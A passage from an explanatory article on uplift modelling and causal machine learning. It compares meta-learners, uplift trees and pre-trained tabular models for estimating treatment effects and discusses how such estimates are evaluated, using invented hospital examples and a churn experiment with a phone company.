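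Nobody can observe which kind a customer is, because that would require seeing both potential outcomes. A customer who buys after a call could be persuadable or a sure thing. Even the share of each kind is uncertain, because uplift is the share of persuadables minus the share of sleeping dogs. An uplift of 2 percentage points could mean 2% persuadables and no sleeping dogs, or 6% persuadables and 4% sleeping dogs. So an uplift model estimates the average effect of contact on customers with the same features, but can't sort customers into the four kinds.

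Marketers usually start with a randomised experiment in which they don't contact a random group of customers. This costs little and ensures that contacted and uncontacted customers differ only by chance. Gutierrez and Gérardy (2016), in *Causal Inference and Uplift Modeling*, write that uplift modelling "crucially relies on randomized experiments". The same methods can work on ordinary records if there is no unmeasured confounding and the other two conditions hold, but the analyst usually must also estimate the propensity.

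### One model or two

In *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) use the term *meta-learner* for a recipe that turns any prediction method into a way of estimating effects. They call the prediction method the *base learner*. It could be a regression, a neural network or a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. In the formulas below, τ(x) is the treatment effect on cases with features x.

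The *S-learner* ("S" for "single") fits one outcome model, μ̂(x, a), to all the cases, with the treatment as one more feature. It then predicts each case's outcome twice, with the treatment set to 1 and to 0, and subtracts:

τ̂(x) = μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0)

*Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) traces this approach to Lo's work in marketing and to a method that epidemiologists call g-computation. Lo used a regression with a term for each feature multiplied by the treatment, so that the estimated effect could vary with the features. Without these terms, a regression estimates the same effect for everyone. In the invented hospital, a linear regression on asthma and intensive care would estimate a benefit of 4.8 points for every patient, which would not help in deciding who should get a place.

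More flexible base learners can represent varying effects, but they may leave out the treatment. Künzel and colleagues point out that a random forest may never split on it, and the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak features, may drop it. The estimated effect is then zero. This helps when the treatment does nothing for most people, but otherwise the S-learner's estimates tend to be too small.

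The *T-learner* ("T" for "two") can't leave the treatment out, because it fits one outcome model to the treated cases and another to the untreated cases:

τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x)

The weakness of using two models is that they make different errors, which don't cancel when we subtract one model's prediction from the other's. Suppose the invented hospital runs a trial of a new drug with 1,000 patients in each of three age groups. In each group, it gives the drug to 50 patients chosen at random. The drug lowers everyone's risk of death by 4 percentage points, and by luck the death rates in the trial match the true risks exactly.

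| | Youngest | Middle | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths without the drug | 76 of 950 (8%) | 76 of 950 (8%) | 190 of 950 (20%) |
| Deaths with the drug | 2 of 50 (4%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Model of risk without the drug | 8% | 8% | 20% |
| Model of risk with the drug | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Estimated benefit | 6 points | 0 points | 6 points |
| True benefit | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |

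Many patients did not take the drug, so the analyst fits a flexible model to them, and it reproduces their death rates. Only 12 of the 150 patients on the drug died, so the analyst uses a straight line for this group to avoid overfitting. The line fits reasonably well and is never off by more than two deaths in any group. But subtracting one model's predictions from the other's makes the drug look useless for the middle group and better than it is for the others. This pattern appears only because one model is a straight line and the other is a flexible curve. Künzel and colleagues give a similar example with ten treated cases, in which the estimated effect jumps up and down although the true effect is constant.

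Subtracting two models can give wrong estimates even when the groups are large. Radcliffe and Surry generated 64,000 artificial records, half of them treated, with two features, x and y, that ranged from 0 to 99. The feature x strongly influenced the outcome but not the effect of the treatment, which depended only on y and rose from 3 to about 8 as y increased. They fitted one decision tree to the treated records and another to the untreated ones. Both trees used only x, because it predicted the outcome far better than y did. Subtracting one tree's predictions from the other's gave estimated effects between 4.6 and 6.5, depending on x. All of that variation was noise, and the estimates missed the increase with y.

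### Imputing the missing outcome

Künzel and colleagues designed the *X-learner* for cases where one group is much larger than the other. It starts with the same two outcome models as the T-learner. It then uses each group's model to fill in the missing potential outcomes of the other group, which gives every case an imputed effect:

treated cases: D = Y − μ̂₀(x)

untreated cases: D = μ̂₁(x) − Y

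Next, it fits a model of the imputed effects in each group, τ̂₁ for treated cases and τ̂₀ for untreated ones. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two:

τ̂(x) = g(x) · τ̂₀(x) + (1 − g(x)) · τ̂₁(x)

The weight g is usually the estimated propensity. When few cases got the treatment, most of the weight goes to τ̂₁, which compares the treated cases' real outcomes with predictions from the larger untreated group.

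In the drug trial, the patients who got the drug have average imputed benefits of 8 − 4, 8 − 4 and 20 − 16, which is 4 points in every age group. The analyst still uses a straight line for this small group, but now to model the benefit instead of the risk, and it fits perfectly because the benefit is the same in every age group. The other patients' imputed benefits depend on the poor model of risk with the drug, so they average 6, 0 and 6. The propensity is 5%, so these benefits get only 5% of the weight, and the final estimates are 4.1, 3.8 and 4.1 points.

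Among the hospital's asthma patients, the untreated group is smaller. The propensity is 95%, so nearly all the weight goes to the 100 patients who got ordinary care.

The X-learner can misestimate effects when the larger group's outcome model is wrong, because the model's errors pass directly into the imputed effects. Adjusting for the propensity could correct some of those errors, but the X-learner uses the propensity only to combine its two effect estimates.

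### Comparing residuals

The *R-learner* ("R" for "residual") first removes the parts of the outcome and the treatment that the features can predict. It comes from Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*. It needs two ordinary predictions: the observed risk, m(x), and the propensity, e(x). Under no unmeasured confounding, the average outcomes of treated and untreated cases follow

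Y − m(x) = (A − e(x)) · τ(x), on average

The left side is how much worse a case did than the records would predict. The bracket on the right is how much more treatment it got than similar cases usually do. Dividing one by the other gives the effect, as the invented hospital's figures show:

| Patients | Treatment minus propensity | Death rate minus observed risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, intensive care | 0.05 | −0.95 points | −19 |
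| Asthma, ordinary care | −0.95 | 18.05 points | −19 |
| No asthma, intensive care | 0.90 | −3.6 points | −4 |
| No asthma, ordinary care | −0.10 | 0.4 points | −4 |

The model of observed risk would do harm if the hospital used it to allocate places, but here it is a useful ingredient. With many features, the R-learner does not divide case by case. It looks for the function τ that minimises

Σ [(Y − m̂(x)) − (A − ê(x)) · τ(x)]²

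The analyst normally gets each case's m̂ and ê from models trained on other cases, which is called *cross-fitting*. Otherwise, a heavily overfitted model would leave residuals close to zero. Subtracting m̂ also removes variation in the outcome that is unrelated to the treatment. *Treatment Heterogeneity for Survival Outcomes* (2022) notes that this makes the estimates more stable.

The R-learner gives little weight to groups whose members nearly all got the same treatment. A group's weight is its size times e(x)(1 − e(x)), which is largest when half its members were treated. Asthma patients are 10% of the invented hospital's patients but have only 5.5% of the weight. The weighting makes no difference if τ can vary with asthma. If the analyst assumes a single effect for everyone, the true average benefit is 5.5 points but the R-learner estimates 4.8. The simple linear regression gave the same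 estimate for the same reason.

### Regressing a score for each case

Another approach is to give each case a score whose average equals the effect, then predict the score from the case's features. Gutierrez and Gérardy describe a simple version for experiments that treat exactly half the customers. It marks customers who were contacted and bought, and those who were not contacted and did not buy. The uplift is twice the share of marked customers, minus one. If 6% of contacted customers and 4% of the others buy, the marked shares are 6% and 96%, which average 51%, so the uplift is 2 percentage points. Any method that predicts a yes-or-no outcome can then estimate uplift by predicting from a customer's features whether they are marked.

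When the groups are unequal, analysts can multiply each outcome by its inverse probability weight and flip the sign for untreated cases. These scores have the right average but vary a lot, and Künzel and colleagues report that the method did poorly in their simulations.

The *DR-learner* reduces this noise by using the doubly robust estimator, which applies the weights only to the outcome models' errors. *CATE meets ML* (2021) gives the score as

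ψ = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x) + A(Y − μ̂₁(x))/ê(x) − (1 − A)(Y − μ̂₀(x))/(1 − ê(x))

*A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (2026) describes a procedure in which the analyst first splits the data in half. The analyst then fits the propensity and outcome models to one half, uses them to calculate scores for cases in the other half, and fits a model that predicts the scores from the features.

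In the drug trial, the T-learner estimated no effect for the middle age group. A patient in that group who took the drug and died gets a score of 18.4, and one who took it and survived gets −1.6. Neither score could be the real effect on one person, which must be −1, 0 or 1. But the scores use the known propensity to correct the outcome model's error, so their average over all 1,000 patients in the group is −0.04, the true effect of −4 points.

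The DR-learner does badly when almost nobody got the option. It divides prediction errors by the share of cases that got it, so a tiny share produces large scores, and a few cases can dominate the estimate. In the middle group, for example, one more death among the 50 patients on the drug would halve the estimated benefit, from 4 points to 2.

### Trees that split on effects

A decision tree divides cases into groups by asking one yes-or-no question at a time. The software tries many questions, keeps the best one, and repeats the process within each group. An ordinary tree keeps the question that best separates cases with different outcomes, while an *uplift tree* keeps the one that best separates cases with different effects. The software estimates the effect on each side of a split by comparing the treated and untreated cases there.

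Radcliffe and Surry grew an uplift tree from their 64,000 artificial records. Five of its six splits were on y, the feature that determined the effect, and its estimates ranged from 3.2 to 8.3. On their measure of how well a model ranks cases by effect, the uplift tree scored 26%, while subtracting one ordinary tree's predictions from another's scored 8%. Subtracting two linear regressions scored 19%, because the influence of x largely cancelled out. They warn that this happened because the artificial data suited linear regression, and that subtracting two models fails again when the patterns are more complicated.

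An early way to choose splits was to look for the largest difference in estimated effect. This favours tiny groups, where chance produces large differences. Radcliffe and Surry instead choose the split with the most statistically significant difference:

t² = (n − 4)(U_R − U_L)² / (C × SSE)

Here n is the number of cases, U_R and U_L are the estimated effects on the two sides, and SSE measures how much outcomes vary within the four cells (treated and untreated cases on each side). C is the sum, over the four cells, of 1 divided by the number of cases in the cell, so a single small cell lowers the score.

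In the invented hospital, splitting on asthma gives a 15-point difference in estimated effect and a t² of about 20. Suppose 40 patients share a rare blood type, half of them got intensive care, and by chance their estimated effect differs from everyone else's by 30 points. Splitting on blood type gives twice the difference, but a t² of only about 9. An uplift tree that used the raw difference would split on blood type first.

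Susan Athey and Guido Imbens developed a related method, the *causal tree*. According to Gutierrez and Gérardy, it chooses the split with the highest average squared effect. Two groups with effects of 2 and 10 have an average squared effect of 52, while two groups with effects of 6 have an average of 36, so the rule favours splits that produce groups with more different effects.

Any such search tends to exaggerate the differences it finds. Suppose a treatment has the same effect on everyone, and an analyst tries 20 unrelated ways of splitting the cases, estimating each difference in effect with a standard error of 2 points. There is about a 60% chance that at least one split will show a difference of more than 4 points, and the tree will use the split with the largest difference. Athey and Imbens address this with *honest* splitting, which uses a random half of the training data to choose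 the splits and the other half to estimate the effect in each group. A difference that arose by chance in the first half will be zero on average in the second.

Honesty leaves only half the data for each task. In *Significance-First Splitting*, Hadjipantelis, Chiang and Nagesh (2026) describe a trade-off between two existing methods and propose a way to combine them. Significance-based trees look for differences in effect directly but don't give valid measures of uncertainty, which honest trees are designed to provide.

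Single trees are also unstable, because a small change in the data can change an early split and everything below it. Radcliffe and Surry call stability the biggest practical challenge in uplift modelling. They make eight resampled copies of the training data, grow the tree on one, and remove splits whose estimated effects vary too much across the others. They also average many trees. A *causal forest*, which Athey developed with Stefan Wager, averages many causal trees. In Künzel and colleagues' simulations, causal forests did about as well as meta-learners that used random forests, but some meta-learners with other base learners did significantly better.

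### Which method suits which data

Künzel and colleagues compared the S-, T- and X-learners in simulations and found that each was best in some of them. The theory behind the R- and DR-learners adds two more cases:

| Situation | Favoured method | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment has no effect on most cases | S-learner | Simulations |
| Outcomes under the two options follow unrelated, complicated patterns | T-learner | Simulations |
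| One group is much larger, or the effect is simpler than the outcomes | X-learner | Simulations and theory |
| The effect is simple and some propensities are close to 0 or 1 | R-learner | Theory |
| The propensity is known or easy to estimate, but outcomes are hard to model | DR-learner | Theory |

The theory mostly concerns how quickly errors shrink as data accumulate. Suppose the outcome depends on one feature and follows an irregular curve without sudden jumps. Künzel and colleagues explain that the best achievable average squared error in estimating the outcome shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/3), where N is the number of cases. If the effect follows a straight line and we could observe it for each case, the error in estimating the effect would shrink in proportion to 1/N. With 100 times as many cases, the error would fall by a factor of about 22 for the curve and 100 for the line.

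The T-learner is generally limited to the slower rate because it estimates the two outcome curves separately. Künzel and colleagues prove that the X-learner can reach the faster rate if the effect is linear and there are enough untreated cases to estimate their outcomes very accurately. They conjecture that a similar result holds much more generally.

Nie and Wager prove a comparable result for the R-learner with one type of base learner. Its error shrinks as fast as if the analyst had known the true propensity and observed risk, even when the estimates of both improve much more slowly. *Towards optimal doubly robust estimation of heterogeneous causal effects* (Kennedy, 2020) shows that the DR-learner has a similar advantage. Its extra error depends on the product of the errors in the propensity and outcome models, as with the doubly robust estimator. Kennedy notes that none of the methods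 Künzel and colleagues studied has this advantage, so they can be expected to inherit larger errors from their outcome models.

The choice between the R- and DR-learners depends partly on the propensities. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, explains that dividing by a small propensity can make the DR-learner's scores very large even if the analyst knows the propensity and the outcome models exactly. If the effect is known to be simple, the R-learner's estimates vary less, because it never divides by the propensity.

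The DR-learner is more convenient than the R-learner when analysts must adjust for many features to remove confounding but want to know how the effect varies with only a few. For example, a hospital might need to adjust for 100 features but only want to know whether asthma patients benefit more. With the DR-learner, the analyst can predict the scores from asthma alone. *Flexibly Estimating and Interpreting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Laparoscopic Surgery* (2023) notes that the R-learner may need quite different methods in this situation.

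With enough data and few features, the choice of learner may hardly matter. Künzel and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which 38,218 Michigan voters got a letter promising to tell their neighbours whether they had voted, while 191,243 got no letter. With only seven features, the S-, T- and X-learners gave similar estimates, and the correlation between the S- and T-learners' estimates was 0.99.

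The researchers then treated the T-learner's estimates as the truth and used them to simulate smaller experiments. The X-learner did best and the T-learner worst. This is fairly good evidence for the X-learner, since the assumed truth came from another of the methods being compared. However, the simulation kept the original experiment's unequal group sizes, which favor the X-learner.

Künzel and colleagues recommend the X-learner unless there is good reason to think that most effects are zero, but their comparison did not include the R- and DR-learners. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) called the X- and R-learners strong choices, based on earlier simulation studies. Simulations favor whichever method best matches the patterns the researchers built in, so they are better evidence of when a method works than of which method is best overall.

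After choosing a meta-learner, the analyst must still choose a base learner. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025) applied 12 combinations of meta-learner and base learner to data from two large trials. In Künzel and colleagues' simulations, the choice of base learner greatly affected accuracy. BART, which is based on sums of trees, did better with small datasets or simple overall patterns, while random forests did better with large datasets or irregular patterns.

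### Pre-trained models

The main development of 2025 and 2026 is a new kind of base learner that has already learned from other tables of data. The best-known is TabPFN, a neural network with the same kind of architecture as a language model. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) explains that TabPFN's developers generate millions of artificial datasets from a wide range of made-up causal systems and train the network to predict the missing outcomes in them. An analyst can then give the network the records from a real dataset together with new cases, and it predicts the outcomes of the new cases in one pass, with no further training.

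TabPFN predicts outcomes, so estimating effects still requires a meta-learner. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports results on RealCause, a benchmark that adds artificial confounding to data from real trials, so that researchers know the true effects. Methods based on networks of this kind took the first seven places, ahead of specialised methods for estimating effects, and TabPFN-2.5 used as a T-learner came first.

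The T-learner, the simplest two-model recipe, did best, which may seem surprising because in theory it can't take advantage of a simple effect. That limitation matters less when both outcome models are very accurate. The developers conclude that improvements in prediction carry over to estimating effects. This was true on this benchmark, but they ran the comparison themselves. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* leaves open whether such a network can match combinations of models built specifically for causal estimation.

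Other researchers want to train networks to estimate effects directly. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that existing networks had learned only to predict, and introduces CausalFM, a method for training them on causal questions instead. Do-PFN, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, also estimates effects from the records an analyst supplies. *Learning to Fluctuate* (2026) is about the statistical theory of this kind of training.

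*Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) uses TabPFN's internal representation of each case instead of its predictions. The method produces several representations by changing which columns are inputs to the network and which it has to predict. Each representation corresponds to a different traditional estimator. The method then estimates a new case's effect from the treated and untreated cases whose representations are most similar to its own.

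Pre-training should help most with small datasets, because the network also uses what it learned from artificial ones. But the invented hospital has only 100 asthma patients in ordinary care, so a pre-trained network's estimate for them would depend partly on what its developers assumed when they created the artificial data. If treatments in that data rarely had effects as large as 19 points, the network could underestimate the benefit of intensive care for asthma patients.

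The TabPFN-2.5 paper describes its strong results as applying to settings without unmeasured confounding. If the invented hospital had not recorded asthma, its records would show only the misleading difference of 5.1 points between the two kinds of care. The same records could come from a hospital where staff assigned care at random and the true average benefit was 5.1 points. A network given only those records would have to produce the same estimate for both hospitals.

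## How can an effect estimate be checked when no one's effect is ever seen?

An analyst can test a model that predicts deaths by comparing its predictions with what happened to patients whose records weren't used to train it. This doesn't work for a model that estimates treatment effects. A treatment's effect on a patient is the difference between the patient's outcomes with and without it, and the record shows only one of those outcomes, so the analyst has no recorded effect to compare with the estimate.

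A randomised trial lets analysts check groups instead. Among patients with similar estimated benefits, those who got the treatment and those who didn't differ only by chance, so the gap between their death rates estimates the group's true benefit. Analysts can make several checks this way, and a model can pass one but fail another. Bokelmann and Lessmann (2022), in *Improving uplift model evaluation on RCT data*, distinguish three: whether the model ranks people in the right order, whether its estimates are the right size, and whether decisions based on it improve outcomes.

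### Drawing the curves

Suppose the invented hospital runs a trial of another drug with 1,200 patients and gives it to 400 of them, chosen at random. An effect model built from earlier data ranks all the patients by estimated benefit, and the analyst divides the ranking into four groups of 300. For simplicity, each group has 100 patients on the drug and 200 without it.

| Estimated benefit | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it | Benefit in this group | Benefit in this group and those above | Deaths avoided so far |
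|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 16 of 100 | 48 of 200 (24%) | 8 points | 8 points | 8 |
| Second | 18 of 100 | 44 of 200 (22%) | 4 points | 6 points | 12 |
| Third | 18 of 100 | 36 of 200 (18%) | 0 points | 4 points | 12 |
| Lowest | 20 of 100 | 32 of 200 (16%) | −4 points | 2 points | 8 |

The *uplift curve* plots the fifth column against the share of patients treated, starting with those the model ranks highest. The *Qini curve* plots the last column, which is

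deaths avoided = deaths without the drug × (number treated / number untreated) − deaths with the drug

In the top half, 92 of the 400 untreated patients died. At that rate, 46 of the 200 treated patients would have died without the drug, but only 34 died, so the drug prevented 12 deaths.

If the model had ranked the patients at random, we would expect the Qini curve to be a straight line through 2, 4, 6 and 8. The actual curve is above that line by 6, 8, 6 and 0. The *Qini coefficient* is the area between the curve and the line, which is 5 deaths, or 1.25 for every 100 patients on the drug. The curve also shows that treating the top half would avoid more deaths than treating everyone, because the drug harms the lowest group. Definitions of both curves vary between papers and software packages, so their areas often aren't comparable.

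### An accurate risk model with a flat curve

Now suppose the analyst ranks the same 1,200 patients with a model that predicts their risk of death without the drug:

| Predicted risk | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 68 of 100 | 140 of 200 (70%) | 2 points |
| Second | 4 of 100 | 12 of 200 (6%) | 2 points |
| Third | 0 of 100 | 4 of 200 (2%) | 2 points |
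| Lowest | 0 of 100 | 4 of 200 (2%) | 2 points |

In these four groups, the risk model has an excellent AUC of 0.91 among the untreated patients. But its uplift curve is flat at 2 points and its Qini coefficient is zero, so it is no better than choosing at random who should get the drug. The effect model's ranking has an AUC of only 0.55, yet it identifies the patients the drug helps. The AUC measures how well a model identifies who will die, and the drug can't prevent most of the deaths in the highest-risk group.

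### Does the ranking beat chance?

These curves are noisy. In the trial, the 8-point benefit in the top group has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect model's Qini coefficient runs from just below 0 to about 2.6, so the trial can't rule out that the ranking is useless. *Heteroscedasticity-aware stratified sampling to improve uplift modeling* (2024) explains that drawing a Qini curve amounts to estimating average effects, which is noisy. Bokelmann and Lessmann reduce the noise by adjusting each outcome for the value predicted from the patient's features. In their tests, this cut the test data needed by about 10%.

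Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, provide a general test of whether a ranking carries any information about effects. They start with how much more the top share u of patients benefits than patients in general:

TOC(u) = average benefit in the top share u − average benefit overall

In the drug trial, this is 6, 4, 2 and 0 points for the top quarter, half, three-quarters and everyone. The *rank-weighted average treatment effect*, or RATE, is a weighted area under this curve:

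RATE = ∫₀¹ α(u) · TOC(u) du

Setting the weight α(u) to u gives the Qini coefficient, and setting it to 1 gives AUTOC, which puts more emphasis on the patients at the very top of the list. If the ranking is unrelated to the effects, the RATE is zero whatever the weights. The analyst redraws the test patients at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the estimate each time to see how far chance could move it from zero. In simulations, AUTOC was better at detecting a useful ranking when the treatment affected only about a tenth of people, and the Qini coefficient was better when the treatment affected most people.

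Yadlowsky and colleagues applied this test to two large trials of intensive blood-pressure treatment, SPRINT and ACCORD-BP. They assessed five rankings: two risk scores that doctors already use, a new risk model and two effect models. They fitted the new models on one trial and tested them on the other. None of the five did detectably better than chance in either trial, although earlier studies had found that the two existing scores separate high-risk from low-risk patients well. Those scores may be a real example of good risk prediction with a flat uplift curve, but the confidence intervals were wide. The benefit may vary little between patients, or the trials may have been too small to detect the variation.

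### Are the estimates the right size?

Suppose the effect model estimates benefits of 13, 9, 5 and 1 points for the four groups in the drug trial. Each estimate is 5 points too high, but the order is right, so the curves don't change. A doctor who treated everyone with a positive estimate would give the drug to all the patients, including the lowest group, where it causes 4 extra deaths per 100. A calibration check would reveal the problem by comparing the average estimate in each group with the benefit observed there. The analyst has to use patients who were not in the training data.

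Yu and Sun (2024), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, show how to compare the accuracy of effect models without seeing any individual effects. The average squared error of an estimate τ̂ expands to

E[(τ̂ − τ)²] = E[τ²] + E[τ̂²] − 2E[τ̂ · τ]

The first term is unknown, but it is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. Yu and Sun call the other two terms Q. An analyst can estimate Q from a trial by replacing τ with an inverse-probability-weighted score that has the same average. A model that predicts no effect for anyone has a Q of zero, so a model with a positive Q is less accurate than assuming that the treatment does nothing. If the observed benefits in the drug trial are the true ones, the model that is 5 points too high has a Q of +1 despite its perfect ranking. A model that predicts a 2-point benefit for everyone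 has a Q of −4.

Another approach uses ordinary test error. *Evaluating and Testing for Actionable Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) fits a model to trial data, makes a second version in which the treatment has the same effect on everyone, and compares how well the two predict new patients' outcomes. If the first predicts better, the variation it found in the treatment's effect is probably real.

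### Estimating what a policy would achieve

A trial can also show how many patients would die under a policy that nobody followed during the trial. The analyst uses only the patients who happened to get what the policy would have given them, and weights each by the inverse of the chance of getting it:

value = average of { 1[A = π(x)] · Y / P(A = π(x) | x) }

Here π(x) is the action the policy assigns to patients with features x. Suppose the policy gives the drug to the half of patients with the highest estimated benefit. In that half, 34 patients on the drug died, and each counts three times because one patient in three got the drug. In the other half, 68 patients without the drug died, and each counts 1.5 times because two in three didn't get it. That makes 204 deaths among 1,200 patients, a death rate of 17%, compared with 18% if everyone got the drug and 20% if nobody did. Giving the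 drug to the half with the highest predicted risk would result in 19%, the same as giving it to a random half.

Analysts can do the same calculation with logged data, a method called *off-policy evaluation*. They then usually have to estimate the propensities, and the answer is right only if there is no unmeasured confounding and positivity holds for the actions the policy assigns.

Individual effect estimates are even harder to check without a trial. One method is to estimate the missing effects with a second model and score the candidate models against those estimates. *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets* (2023) warns of "congeniality bias", where this method favours candidates built like the second model. *Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation* (2022) notes that researchers have proposed many such criteria but don't understand well how they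 compare.

### Benchmarks with made-up outcomes

Developers of new methods often avoid these problems by using *semi-synthetic benchmarks*, which combine the features of real people with outcomes generated from a formula. Since the formula gives both potential outcomes, researchers know the true effects. The most popular is IHDP, based on 747 premature babies from a trial of specialist childcare. Its creators removed a non-random part of the treated group to imitate ordinary records. In the usual version, the average outcomes are

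without childcare: μ₀(x) = exp((x + A)β)

with childcare: μ₁(x) = xβ − ω

Here A is fixed, while β (a list of weights) and ω change between versions of the dataset. The value of ω keeps the average effect on the treated children at 4.

Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021), in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, criticise how researchers use this benchmark. (CATE, the conditional average treatment effect, is the average effect on cases with given features.) In the benchmark, one outcome follows an exponential curve and the other a straight line, so the effect is as complicated as the outcomes. This favours methods that predict the two outcomes and subtract, and removes the advantage of methods that look for a simple effect directly. In an earlier study, a neural network that predicts both outcomes had an average error of 0.88, while a causal forest, which estimates the effect directly,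 had 3.8.

Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, tested this explanation by adding the exponential curve to the treated outcome as well, which made the effect a straight line. Almost all the comparisons between methods reversed, and the causal forest did best.

When researchers average errors across 100 versions of IHDP, a few extreme versions dominate the result, because the standard deviation of the true effects ranges from 0.04 to 51.51. Curth and colleagues point out that these extreme versions are the least realistic, because they make childcare very harmful to some children, which doesn't fit the original trial's results. A good score on IHDP is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on real data.

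### What tests on real trials find

Yu and Sun tested 16 methods on data from 12 large randomised trials. They repeatedly drew training samples in which treatment depended on people's features, as it would in ordinary records, and kept other participants for a randomised test. This gave 43,200 pairs of training and test data. In 62% of cases, the estimated effects were less accurate than assuming no effect. Where a model that assumed the same effect for everyone was more accurate than assuming no effect, only 20% of the estimates were more accurate than that model.

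The R-learner, the DR-learner and related methods have the best theoretical guarantees, but they did worse than assuming no effect 71% of the time. An S-learner using boosted decision trees won most often, coming first in about a quarter of the comparisons and doing worse than assuming no effect in only 6%. S-learners tend to underestimate effects, which may have helped if the true effects were small. The results are a strong reason not to trust the size of these estimates, but they don't show that the rankings were useless, since a model can rank people perfectly and still have a positive Q.

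*Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* reports a failure to rank patients by how much treatment helps them. The researchers fitted 17 methods to two trials of aspirin after a stroke, with about 20,000 patients each. In the training data, patients predicted to benefit did better with aspirin, and those predicted to be harmed did worse. This pattern disappeared in test patients from the same trial and when the methods were trained on one trial and tested on the other. The researchers conclude that none of the methods was reliable. But if aspirin helps nearly everyone by about the same amount, there were few differences between patients for any method to find.

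Effects vary detectably in some data. Yadlowsky and colleagues ranked 320,000 people from online advertising experiments in two ways, by estimated effect and by the predicted chance of a visit or purchase without an ad. Both rankings did better than a random one. For website visits, the effect ranking had a 25% higher AUTOC, but the Qini coefficients did not differ significantly because the effect ranking's advantage was confined to the top 10% of people.

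Different measures can therefore rank models differently. *UpliftBench* (Li, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven families of datasets. Across 100 versions of IHDP, a model's Qini coefficient had almost no relation to its accuracy. The Qini coefficient ranked the more accurate of two models higher 52% of the time, compared with 73% for the area under the uplift curve. Li could not explain the failure and did not detect it in two other families of datasets, so it may be specific to IHDP. *Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases* (2026) also found the Qini coefficient less reliable than measures based on average effects on deliberately biased data.

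Li's other main result uses data from an American job-training experiment and a policy of training everyone whose estimated effect was positive. Choosing a model by its Qini coefficient or uplift curve led to policies no better than those from a model chosen at random, while choosing by the policy's estimated value led to better ones. Adjusting the cut-off for training removed 81% of the loss from choosing by the Qini coefficient. The problem disappeared when the policy was to train a fixed share of people, because then only the order in which the model ranked them mattered. These results come from repeated splits of one small dataset, so they can't show how often the problem occurs.

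## Does choosing by estimated effect beat choosing by predicted risk in practice?

Choosing by estimated effect has usually done better, but much of the evidence is indirect. A direct test would randomly assign people to two policies, one that helps those at highest predicted risk and one that helps those with the largest estimated benefit, and compare the outcomes. The best-known studies instead take one finished experiment and use off-policy evaluation to estimate what each policy would have achieved. This requires no new experiment, and the original random assignment protects against confounding, but it can't show what happens when an organisation adopts the policy.

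Much of the evidence comes from companies trying to stop customers from leaving, which marketers call *churn*.

### Phone calls that drove customers away

*The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) describes an experiment with a South American mobile phone company. Its customers bought a fixed amount of credit each month and paid for more if they ran out. The researchers selected 64,147 customers who were spending well above their plan. The company phoned a random 54,089 of them to recommend a plan that had a higher monthly fee but would have lowered their total bill in each of the previous three months. Anyone who accepted also got $15 of extra credit a month for three months. The other 10,058 customers got no call.

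Over the next three months, 10.0% of the called customers left, compared with 6.4% of the others. The campaign therefore lost the company about 1,950 customers, while only 828 accepted the offer. Customers who were already thinking of leaving had less reason to accept, so comparing those who accepted with the uncalled customers would have wrongly suggested that the campaign worked, since only 5.9% of the 828 left.

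Ascarza and colleagues suggest that the calls made customers realise how easily they could switch and how much they had been overspending. Of the customers who turned down the offer, 8.2% changed plans anyway, compared with 6.5% of those who got no call. The researchers also checked whether contact alone might drive customers away, using another campaign in which the company texted customers about a discounted handset. Churn was 0.54% among those who declined that offer and 0.41% among those who got no text, but the difference was not significant. This is weak evidence that contact alone doesn't drive customers away, since a text is easier to ignore than a call.

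The researchers report that the calls did more harm among customers who were likelier to leave, such as those whose spending varied a lot. If so, ranking by risk would pick out the people the company should leave alone. But their evidence on who was likely to leave comes partly from a model of the whole sample, and 84% of the sample had been assigned to get a call. The model therefore partly reflects the damage done by the calls. The problem is visible in four groups of about 2,565 customers each, where the last column combines called and uncalled customers:

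| Customers' past spending | Left without a call | Left after a call | Effect of the call | Observed churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable, slightly above plan | 7.3% | 15.0% | +7.8 points | 13.8% |
| Variable, far above plan | 6.8% | 14.3% | +7.5 points | 13.1% |
| Steady, far above plan | 7.5% | 9.3% | +1.8 points | 9.0% |
| Steady, slightly above plan | 8.8% | 8.1% | −0.7 points | 8.2% |

A company that ranked these groups by observed churn would start with the customers its calls harmed most. If it ranked them by churn without a call, it would start with the only group the calls might have helped. This difference suggests that the calls themselves created some of the apparent link between risk and harm. It doesn't support targeting by risk, because the rates without a call are close enough that their order could be due to chance.

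Even in the last group, it is unclear whether the calls helped. The estimated reduction in churn is 0.66 percentage points with a standard error of 1.55, so the true effect could be anything from about 3.7 points less churn to 2.4 points more. The experiment gives the company a strong reason not to call every customer, but it provides little evidence that calling any of them reduces churn.

### Ranking customers by their response

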